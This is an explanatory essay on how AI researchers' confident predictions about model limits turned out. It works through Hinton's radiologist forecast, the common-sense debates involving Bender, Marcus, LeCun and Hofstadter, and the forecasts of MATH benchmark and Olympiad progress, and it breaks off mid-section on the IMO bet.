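# How AI researchers' confident claims about the near-term limits of models turned out

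## What counts as a claim about model limits, and how to score it

AI researchers often say publicly that AI systems will not be able to do something for a long time, or will do it reliably within a year or two. People outside the field rely on these predictions, for example when a government decides whether to regulate or a company decides how much to spend on safeguards. These decisions depend on which abilities will arrive and when, and the researchers who build the systems are the obvious people to ask. Some researchers underestimate the systems, so a dangerous ability can arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Others overestimate them, and a promised ability or safety fix does not appear on time.

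Most of the claims concern language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions, as they did for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A reasoning model is a language model that has also learned to write out its reasoning at length before answering, through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). An agent is a model that takes many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to finish a task. Researchers compare models over time using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a score. A benchmark can settle a dispute about what a model can do, but only for tasks like those in the set.

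### The parts of a claim

A statement counts as a prediction if it rules something out. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, apply this test to any statement about future AI, including assertions that something is impossible. Some sweeping claims rule out very little. One of their examples is Bruce Edmonds's argument that no algorithm can outperform all others in every circumstance. A machine could beat every human in every situation humans meet without contradicting this argument, so it doesn't prove that general AI cannot exist, although it sounds as if it does.

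*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, sorts AI predictions into four types: dated milestones, conditional scenarios, plans (claims that building AI a certain way will work) and statements about obstacles, including claims that an approach cannot succeed. A promise that agents will do office work by a certain year is a dated milestone. The claim that models trained only on text can never have common sense is a statement about an obstacle, and such statements seldom include a date.

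Scoring either sort of claim requires identifying the speaker, date, ability, scope, deadline and confidence. Scope causes the most trouble. "This model cannot do it" is an observation that anyone with access to the model can quickly check. "This architecture cannot do it" also covers larger or better-trained models of the same design, and "no machine can do it" includes designs not yet invented. Speakers often show one model failing and conclude that its architecture can't do the task. If a bigger model with the same architecture later succeeds, the conclusion was wrong, but the observation about the first model still holds.

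A claim also needs to define the ability, including what help the model may have. In 2023 Jessica Taylor, who compiles yearly lists of AI forecasts, posed a puzzle that asks for 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She guessed that by July 2025 models might solve that exact puzzle but would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy. Readers commenting on her *2023 in AI predictions* tried the puzzle on OpenAI's GPT-4. One got 18 words, asked for 20, and then got a correct answer. In another attempt the model wrote a program to search for a solution, and readers disagreed about whether the program checked the right condition. Whether GPT-4 could do the puzzle depends on whether hints and code count. For a set of similar puzzles, Taylor and one commenter agreed that the model had to give a correct answer without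 anyone pointing out mistakes along the way.

The exact words matter because famous predictions change as people retell them. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the sources of several such predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. A scorer can also distort a claim by choosing the version that is easiest to refute. Armstrong and colleagues recommend scoring the most reasonable version that could still prove false, and judging it as the author wrote it at the time, without later clarifications.

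### Five verdicts

Once a claim is in parts, one of five verdicts applies.

- Right: the predicted event happened by the deadline or, where the speaker said that models would not do something, the deadline passed without it.
- Wrong: the deadline passed without the predicted event, or a model did what the speaker had ruled out.
- Came true late: the event happened, but after the deadline.
- Cannot be scored: the wording is too loose for two fair readers to agree on what would settle it.
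- Still open: the deadline lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter yet.

An example of the last is *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a task-by-task model from December 2025, which predicts that radiologists probably won't lose their jobs to AI in the next five years. Nobody can score that prediction as correct until the end of 2030.

A claim that models will never do something can be scored as wrong or left open, but it can't be scored as right unless the speaker adds a date. For example, an engineer who worked on the Boeing 247, an airliner with ten seats, supposedly said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane. One bigger plane was enough to refute him, but even fifty years without one would not have proved him right, because someone could still have built one later. Undated sceptical claims are therefore at a disadvantage in any tally of verdicts, though the sceptic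 also never has to concede on a fixed day.

### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

A verdict leaves out how sure the speaker was. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency: of the things that a calibrated person calls 90% likely, about 90% happen. The usual measure for a single forecast is the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose two researchers forecast that a model will pass some test by December, one at 95% and the other at 60%, and the model fails. The confident one scores (0.95 − 0)², or about 0.90, and the cautious one (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. If the model passes, they score 0.0025 and 0.16. So the confident researcher gains about 0.16 over the cautious one by being right and loses about 0.54 by being wrong, which is a good trade only if such events happen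 more than 77.5% of the time. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who says 95% about events that happen 70% of the time averages 0.27, which is worse than refusing to take a view.

We can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's calibration from one failure. A perfectly calibrated person who makes twenty independent forecasts at 95% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one fail. Five or more failures would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence, since that would happen by luck less than three times in a thousand. But this calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI rarely are. A single new training method can overturn a dozen claims in the same month, and those failures then amount to something closer to one mistake.

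Researchers speaking in public hardly ever give a probability. "Obviously" and "no chance" suggest at least 95% confidence, but a scorer who writes down 0.95 is choosing that number for the speaker. Most individual claims can only be judged on whether they came true, and Brier scores are suited mainly to surveys and tournaments that ask for probabilities.

### A worked example: Hinton on radiologists

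At a machine learning conference held in Toronto on 27 October 2016 by Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. He then hedged a little, saying "It might be 10 years", as a trainee physician quoted him in The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading researchers on the stage, did not object.

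Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would perform the diagnostic task from his prescription that people should stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription also depended on beliefs about hospitals, patients and pay, which were outside it.

| Part | Ability | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What he claimed | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | Medicine needs no newly trained radiologists |
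| Scope | Any deep-learning system | The whole profession |
| Deadline | October 2021, or perhaps October 2026 | None, but the advice applied at once |
| Confidence | "Completely obvious", then softened | Flat advice |
| Verdict | Wrong at five years | Wrong so far |

A fairly direct test of the ability claim came just after the first deadline. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave a commercial AI tool ten mock versions of one part of the exam that British radiologists must pass. Each had 30 X-ray images and a pass mark of 27. Twenty-six radiologists who had recently passed the real exam sat the same papers. Excluding the images it could not handle, the tool averaged 79.5% and passed two of the ten papers, while the average radiologist got 84.8% and passed four. If those images are counted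 as wrong, as they would be for a human candidate, the tool got 206 of 300 right and failed all ten. This was only one product, but the researchers picked it because no other on the market read both chest and bone X-rays, so deep learning that did better than radiologists across their work was not for sale in 2022.

Ten years after the conference, the comparison is much closer. The best evidence from real patients is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the AI arm, software scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of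 cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both arms correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Between screening rounds, cancers surfaced in 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

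These are strong results for AI, but they compare radiologists with AI to radiologists without it. No arm of the trial let the software decide alone. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) note in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* that a radiologist also remained accountable throughout a British trial in which AI replaced the second reader and cut human reading by 46%.

General-purpose models working alone have quickly narrowed the gap with radiologists. In September 2025, radiologists scored 83% on the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a benchmark of 50 hard cases, while trainees scored 45% and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. The 2026 version has 200 cases and deducts points for confident mistakes. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the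 best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on the share of correct diagnoses. Hinton's claim about ability therefore did not come true by the deadline he called obvious. "Came true late" may soon be the fairer verdict, and is already arguable for some narrow reading tasks, but he spoke of radiologists in general, and no model has yet outperformed them in these tests.

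The jobs claim failed by a wider margin. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, yet there are still too few, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Radiology training there often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 despite Hinton's claim would have qualified during a shortage. Rising demand is part of the reason, as radiologists' case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Another is that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Reading scans also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, by one estimate that Gans cites.

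Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction". He said he had not expected cheaper readings to lead to more scans, and had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted images. He also restated the prediction as a forecast that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years. This changed the claim from who would read scans better to who would read them. His explanations are useful, but the prediction has to be scored on what he said in 2016.

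### Which claims get collected

Several websites now keep public ledgers of AI predictions. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the site AI Forecast Ledger, marks Hinton's claim "missed" because the American radiologist workforce grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. An anonymous archive called Boys Who Cried AI also files the claim as a prediction about the labour market. The verdict is correct, but headcount is poor evidence of whether the software had the ability Hinton predicted. If hospitals had dismissed radiologists to save money while the software still read scans worse than radiologists did, his claim would have counted as a success under the same rule.

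The larger problem with ledgers is how claims are selected. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and four were wrong, all because they overestimated AI. Taylor's list *2025 in AI predictions* has a similar skew. Of the twelve forecasts about 2025 that she scored, nine overestimated AI, and the only clear underestimate was her own guess about the word puzzle. The likely cause, as Taylor herself says, is that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Readers of her 2023 list had complained that it left out sceptics. She added some, but a quick search had found no dated predictions from Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng, two prominent researchers who doubted that human-level AI was close.

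A list of tasks that sceptics said language models couldn't do, but that models later solved, contains only underestimates, while a list chosen by the opposite rule contains only overestimates. Neither list shows whether researchers as a group expect too much or too little, because both leave out the claims that nobody found worth repeating.

Scoring long-dated claims before their deadlines also biases the results against sceptics. If one researcher claims that models will not do something before 2030 and another claims that they will, a model that does it in 2026 proves the sceptic wrong and the optimist right. If no model has done it by then, neither claim can be scored until 2030.

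One remedy is to search for every prediction of a given kind, memorable or not. Two researchers did this for the database behind Armstrong and Sotala's paper. They found 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates spanned more than a century. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of all the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open. Even a wide search can draw heavily on a few groups, though. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012.

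Armstrong and colleagues read this record as a sign of general overconfidence among experts, which they attribute to the nature of the task. Research in other fields shows that experts judge well when problems repeat and feedback comes quickly, and a forecast of human-level AI in twenty years meets neither condition. They add that it is easier to predict when hard work on a known path will be finished than when someone will make a discovery that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote.

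Unlike those old forecasts, claims about the abilities of the next few models can usually be checked within a year or two, often against a benchmark score. This should favour the experts, because a researcher who is wrong has the chance to notice and adjust before making the next claim.

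## 2019 to 2022: claims that models trained on text would lack common sense

In AI research, common sense means the everyday knowledge that people seldom state, such as that rain-soaked flour is no good for baking. Language models had little of it in 2019. That May, Rowan Zellers and colleagues released HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark in which the task is to pick which of four endings best continues a description of an ordinary scene. People chose correctly more than 95% of the time, and the best model less than 48%. Over the next three years, several prominent researchers argued that such gaps would last, mostly because the models learned only from text, but none of them set a deadline.

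### The octopus argument

Two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, made the most theoretical case. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the debate, traces the debate to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018. Bender and Koller then set out their reasoning in *Climbing Towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper that won a prize at that year's main computational linguistics conference.

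In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

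In the thought experiment, the octopus handles small talk with A well. A then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it may get by with the kind of praise B used to send. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus fails because a stock reply won't help and it doesn't know what the words refer to.

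Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. To understand an expression is to work out the speaker's intent from it. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only expressions, so on this definition it can't learn what speakers intend by them. The same holds for a model that learns from text alone, however well it predicts the next word. A high test score can't refute this thesis, because a test only shows that the model produced suitable expressions. The verdict is therefore "cannot be scored". The thesis may still be correct, but the dispute is over what understanding is.

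The story also contains a prediction about behaviour, namely that a system that learns only from text will fail when it has to connect words to things in an unfamiliar situation. To illustrate this, Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the bear message and some simple sums written out in words, and it answered badly. GPT-3 came out a few weeks before the conference. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, tried the same prompts on it that summer and got correct sums and usable advice about the bear. The examples were almost immediately wrong as a guide to what the next text-only model would fail at.

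GPT-3 was in a much better position than the octopus. It had learned from a large part of the web, which includes plenty of text about bears, while the octopus had only two people's conversation. Bender and Koller could reply that a truly new situation would still defeat GPT-3, but nobody can test that claim until they say how new the situation has to be. The bear matters less than a concession they made about a second thought experiment, in which a model learns from computer code alone and then has to work out what a program will do. They granted that the model might conceivably learn this if the code came with tests that pair inputs with expected results, and if its developers had equipped it to recognise those tests. Ordinary writing often contains something similar, because people describe what somebody did and what happened next.

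### The GPT-3 tests of 2020

In January 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong and concluded that the model could not follow a simple sequence of events. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* (2020) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered all the questions its author tried from that list. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, then wrote new questions. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. Marcus and Davis (2020) reported in MIT Technology Review that August that they had found major problems "in every domain of reasoning and comprehension that we tested".

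The full results appear in Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Each prompt was the start of a short story for GPT-3 to continue. In one, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead." Nearly all the prompts were run twice, once at a setting that always returns the model's most probable continuation and once with some randomness. Of the 157 runs, Marcus and Davis graded 71 as successes (45%), 70 as failures (45%) and 16 as flawed (10%).

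These percentages don't measure how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out the ones it answered sensibly. They kept no record of how many they threw out. For this reason, they call the totals "essentially meaningless" and warn other researchers against using the set as a benchmark. If anything, 45% is a surprisingly good score on prompts chosen because a closely related system had failed them.

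Two years later, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, gave 80 of the same prompts to an updated GPT-3 and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few prompts. The mistakes were subtler, and the model went off topic less often, but some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that a log with six frogs would have seven after two left and three more joined, but in 2022 it answered five.

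Performance improved sharply with GPT-4, released in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) describes a test on 15 of Marcus's best-known problems, drawn from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 lists. GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly, and models in 2026 routinely answer questions of this kind. Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 often lacked common sense, but anyone who took their examples as evidence of a lasting limit on language models was proved wrong within three years.

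### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought language models would remain limited because they don't learn by watching the world. In January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that what they learn this way may be the basis of common sense. He said this also explains why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

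LeCun's example was an object on a table. If you push the table, the object obviously moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000". This claim is much better than most because it is about a particular fact, includes a reason and applies to models of any size.

LeCun's claim that models trained on text would lack common sense was wrong, and it held for about fourteen months at most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out in a widely read essay of June 2024 that GPT-4 easily answered common-sense questions of the kind LeCun had in mind, and an earlier model may have done so too. LeCun might object that GPT-4 had not learned from text alone, since it could also take images as input. But DeepSeek's R1, a text-only reasoning model released in January 2025, can answer them as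 well.

LeCun was wrong about what text contains. An object resting on a moving surface is a standard exercise in physics textbooks. Friction carries the object along if the surface accelerates at no more than μg, where μ measures how strongly the two surfaces grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ at 0.4, a cup stays in place on the table up to about 3.9 metres per second squared and slides above that. Novels and news reports contain the same knowledge in a less exact form when they describe somebody bumping a table and spilling the drinks. A model can learn the rule from thousands of such passages even if none of them states it.

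LeCun kept to his general view. Citi Newsroom reported that at the Viva Tech conference in Paris in June 2023, he said systems trained purely on text "don't have any understanding of the underlying reality of the real world". This claim was about what models understand, whereas the table example had been about what they could answer, so it is closer to the octopus thesis and harder to score.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

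In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He opened with Hinton's prediction about radiologists as an example of hype, but mainly disputed the idea that models will keep improving as developers make them larger. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular patterns in how prediction error falls as a model gets more data, parameters and computing power. Marcus replied that these patterns might not continue, and that predicting words well isn't the same as comprehension. He wrote that models even larger than GPT-3 were beginning to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that the field might already be near diminishing returns. He recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as in ordinary software.

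The title can't be judged right or wrong, because Marcus didn't say how little progress would count as a wall. His claim about common sense was wrong within a year. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense reasoning, up from 85.5% for GPT-3.5 and about the same as humans.

Marcus has since said that his main claim in 2022 was the narrower one that more training data alone would not solve hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) or reasoning. This version has held up better. Much of the later progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning and from letting models work at length before they answer. Many models now also run code or call a calculator, which somewhat resembles the hybrids he wanted. But neural networks trained by reinforcement learning are still a form of deep learning, which the title said was hitting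 a wall.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In *The Economist* in June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described how he and a colleague, David Bender, had tested GPT-3 with nonsensical questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered that they usually eat toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that the model had no idea that it had no idea.

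Hofstadter reported GPT-3's answers accurately, but they depended partly on how he asked. A base language model continues a text in the most likely way, and a list of questions is usually followed by answers. Users had already found in July 2020 that GPT-3 could identify many nonsense questions if the prompt warned that some might be nonsense and supplied a phrase for saying so. Models took longer to do this without such a prompt. Early versions of ChatGPT still named a record holder for crossing the English Channel on foot. GPT-4 usually pointed out that nobody can do it, and current models usually catch questions as plainly absurd as Hofstadter's.

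About a year after the article, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard. He said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He was still critical of the models' writing, and that July he complained in *The Atlantic* about a lifeless essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice. His reversal is evidence of how surprised a leading expert was, but it doesn't make his new forecast any more reliable than the old one.

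### From a failed prompt to a limit

Most of these arguments infer a limit on all models of a kind from one model's silly answer. The blogger Scott Alexander criticized this inference in *My Bet* (2022). The image generator DALL-E made careless mistakes, and he expected a slightly better model to fix most of them. A reader objected that the mistakes showed DALL-E had no internal model of the world, and that no small improvement would give it one. Alexander replied that GPT-3 had solved many of the problems Marcus found in GPT-2, and that an updated GPT-3 was solving some of those Marcus found in GPT-3. Alexander tested six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the MIT Technology Review article and got four right answers, one doubtful one and one wrong one.

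Davis and Marcus replied, correctly, that Alexander's test was biased. Someone who retests only past failures can find improvement but never deterioration, and the frog question shows that deterioration happens. Yet their own 2020 results contain a stronger objection to the inference than his. One of the six prompts describes a dinner party and a table too wide for the doorway. At the first setting, GPT-3's answer was to cut the door in half with a table saw, which became one of its best-known failures. At the second setting, the same model's answer to the same prompt was to take the table apart, and Marcus and Davis graded that a success. The prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette also failed at one setting and succeeded at the other. No better model was needed to show that GPT-3 could produce sensible answers to these two prompts, though not reliably.

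A single failure shows that a model is unreliable. Showing that it lacks an ability takes many differently worded versions of the task and several tries at each. Showing that a whole kind of system can't acquire the ability also requires either failures that persist as models improve or a sound argument that they will persist. A single success doesn't show that a model is reliable, which enthusiasts often forget when they post one.

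The selection of examples adds to the problem. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis says that his published results are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 got right. He also left out several tests with Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret, because he was confident GPT-3 would do well on them. Davis is unusually open about this, since most people who collect silly answers don't report how many sensible ones they discarded.

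Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), accepted that Alexander's account was accurate but incomplete. He also offered a bet, quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), that with unrestricted access to GPT-4 he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning "within a day of playing around with it". Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They probably would have, since within days of GPT-4's release users were posting simple questions about the order of words and letters that it got wrong. But the bet did not specify which failures would remain, so winning it would not have shown that any particular ability was out of reach.

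One reader of the GPT-4 retest proposed a fairer test. If a class of problems is inherently hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark from it that new models keep failing. HellaSwag was designed to be hard for models, but it stayed hard for less than four years. In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* (2024), Kelsey Piper writes that experts used to tell her deep learning could never be used for programming, which had since become one of the models' strengths. She thought sceptics should question their own scepticism more, but she also called people who expected general AI within a few years wildly overconfident.

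In the blog post *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked readers whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI. Davis commented that he had not, even in 2019, and called his record on predictions of all kinds "dismal". Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory had seemed well understood and had suggested that such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. LeCun's reasoning about the table had a similar flaw, because he based his confidence about what models could not learn on an incomplete account of how they learn.

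### Contamination and altered wording

Critics reasonably reply to retests like the one with GPT-4 that a model might answer a famous question correctly because it has seen the question discussed in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. By 2023 Marcus's examples had been on the web for years, and OpenAI trains its models on web text. Marcus advises against testing a model with well-known examples word for word, and some readers of the GPT-4 retest suspected that OpenAI had deliberately added his questions to the training data.

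Others doubted that this explained the result, because articles about GPT-3's blunders mostly reprint the blunders, and a model that copied them would repeat the wrong answers. But Marcus and Davis often printed the right answer too, which weakens that argument. In 2020 GPT-3's answer was to dry out rain-soaked flour, and they commented that such flour has to be thrown out. They also noted that people usually get a wide table through a door by tipping it on its side. The 2022 version's answers were to buy new flour and turn the table sideways. This could reflect memory or better common sense. If it was memory, it was incomplete, since they had also explained that flour covered in detergent would be unsafe, and the 2022 version's answer was still to dig through the detergent to reach it.

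Another suspicion was that people had corrected some of GPT-3's answers by hand. GPT-3 at first gave various rambling answers to a question about Donald Trump's tweets and the North Korean economy, but later gave the same sensible sentence on every try. A stored answer could explain this change, but so could training that made the model more cautious and consistent.

Testers can get around most contamination by changing a problem's wording or details so that a remembered answer no longer fits. Psychologists found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on the standard versions of classic short scenarios, but that small changes could make its answers badly wrong. One reader rephrased a couple of Marcus's own examples and reported that GPT-4 did just as well on them. That suggests the improvement was real, but two informal tests can't show how much of it came from contamination. LeCun's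 table example is easier to vary, because a tester can change the object, the surface and the force of the push, and today's models handle such changes.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun, who has left Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, still thinks language models are missing something basic. He described three limits in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

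LeCun argues that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but that there is no workable way to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He concludes that a machine that learns from the physical world has to ignore the details it cannot predict, much as a physicist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking each molecule. His alternative, called JEPA, learns simplified descriptions of this kind and makes its predictions in terms of them.

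His second limit concerns planning. Suppose a system has a world model, which takes the present state of things and a possible action and predicts the state that will follow. It can then search for a series of actions that leads to a goal, even in a situation it has never met. LeCun says that a pure language model does no such search and has to be trained for every situation it may encounter. (He also argues that a model's small errors compound over a long answer, which matters most for agents.)

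The third limit is closest to his table example. He says developers train models on experts' answers to common questions, but there is always a "long tail" of other questions on which a model that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". Unlike his 2022 claim, which named one fact that no text-trained model would ever learn, this one names no specific fact, so any single blunder is enough to confirm it. Testing it would require writing new everyday questions, giving them to both people and models, and seeing whether the models still fail more often.

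LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he predicts that making today's systems bigger won't be enough because the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" first. He says that current AI does not come close to animals in planning or in understanding the physical world. The testable part of his prediction is that no scaled-up language model will learn an unfamiliar physical task about as quickly as a person does. By his own example of the teenage driver, he would be wrong if such a model learned to drive safely in ordinary traffic after about 20 hours of practice.

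Judging LeCun's claim first requires deciding what counts as a language model. He already says that systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). If the label also excludes models that learn from images or use tools, his claim hardly applies to the leading systems of 2026, so their successes could not refute it. The more natural reading includes such models, and on that reading the claim is still open.

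## 2021 to 2026: claims about mathematics

A mathematics problem usually has a definite answer, so claims about what models can do in mathematics are easier to score than claims about common sense. Many of the mathematics claims also included a number or a date. Most of the numbers were too low and most of the dates were too late, with the biggest errors on the hardest problems.

### The MATH benchmark

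*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems, each with a single final answer that a program can check. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-2, got 6.9% right. They also gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems, calculating by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

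Larger models scored only slightly higher. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. Scores rose by about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, so reaching 40% would take roughly 26 more tenfold increases, or about 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and wrote that, if the trend continued, strong mathematical reasoning would need new algorithms as well as bigger models.

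In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, set up a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for money by predicting progress on four benchmarks. Their central estimate for the best MATH score by 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual best was 50.3%, by Google's Minerva model. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, places this result in the "far tails" of the forecast distribution. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

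The miss was partly bad luck, because Google published the result on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. A one-day delay would not have made that forecast accurate, because it put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile even for 2026.

AI researchers would probably have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2021 Steinhardt said publicly that he was surprised by how bold the forecasts were, especially the prediction of more than 50% by 2025. He believes he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. At least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The forecasters did somewhat overestimate progress in one area, classifying images that had been altered to fool a classifier.

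Hendrycks and colleagues did better than the forecasters, because they had only said that size alone would not be enough. PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8% on MATH. Google built Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, which raised the score to 33.6%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 50.3%. The verdict on their claim is therefore "right". Even so, readers who saw the figure of 10³⁵ parameters would hardly have expected a model to pass 40% fifteen months later. Their paper also reported that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, which reasoning models now do as standard.

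Steinhardt's next forecast was much better. In July 2022 he predicted the scores for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, which means he had slightly overestimated progress. This is some evidence that researchers can learn from quick feedback, at least when the next question resembles the last.

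### Olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, were arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. They looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed and settled on an AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%".

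*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano thought a machine might manage this by luck, because it had four chances and some exams contain several problems that suit a computer. He put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem on an exam below 4%.

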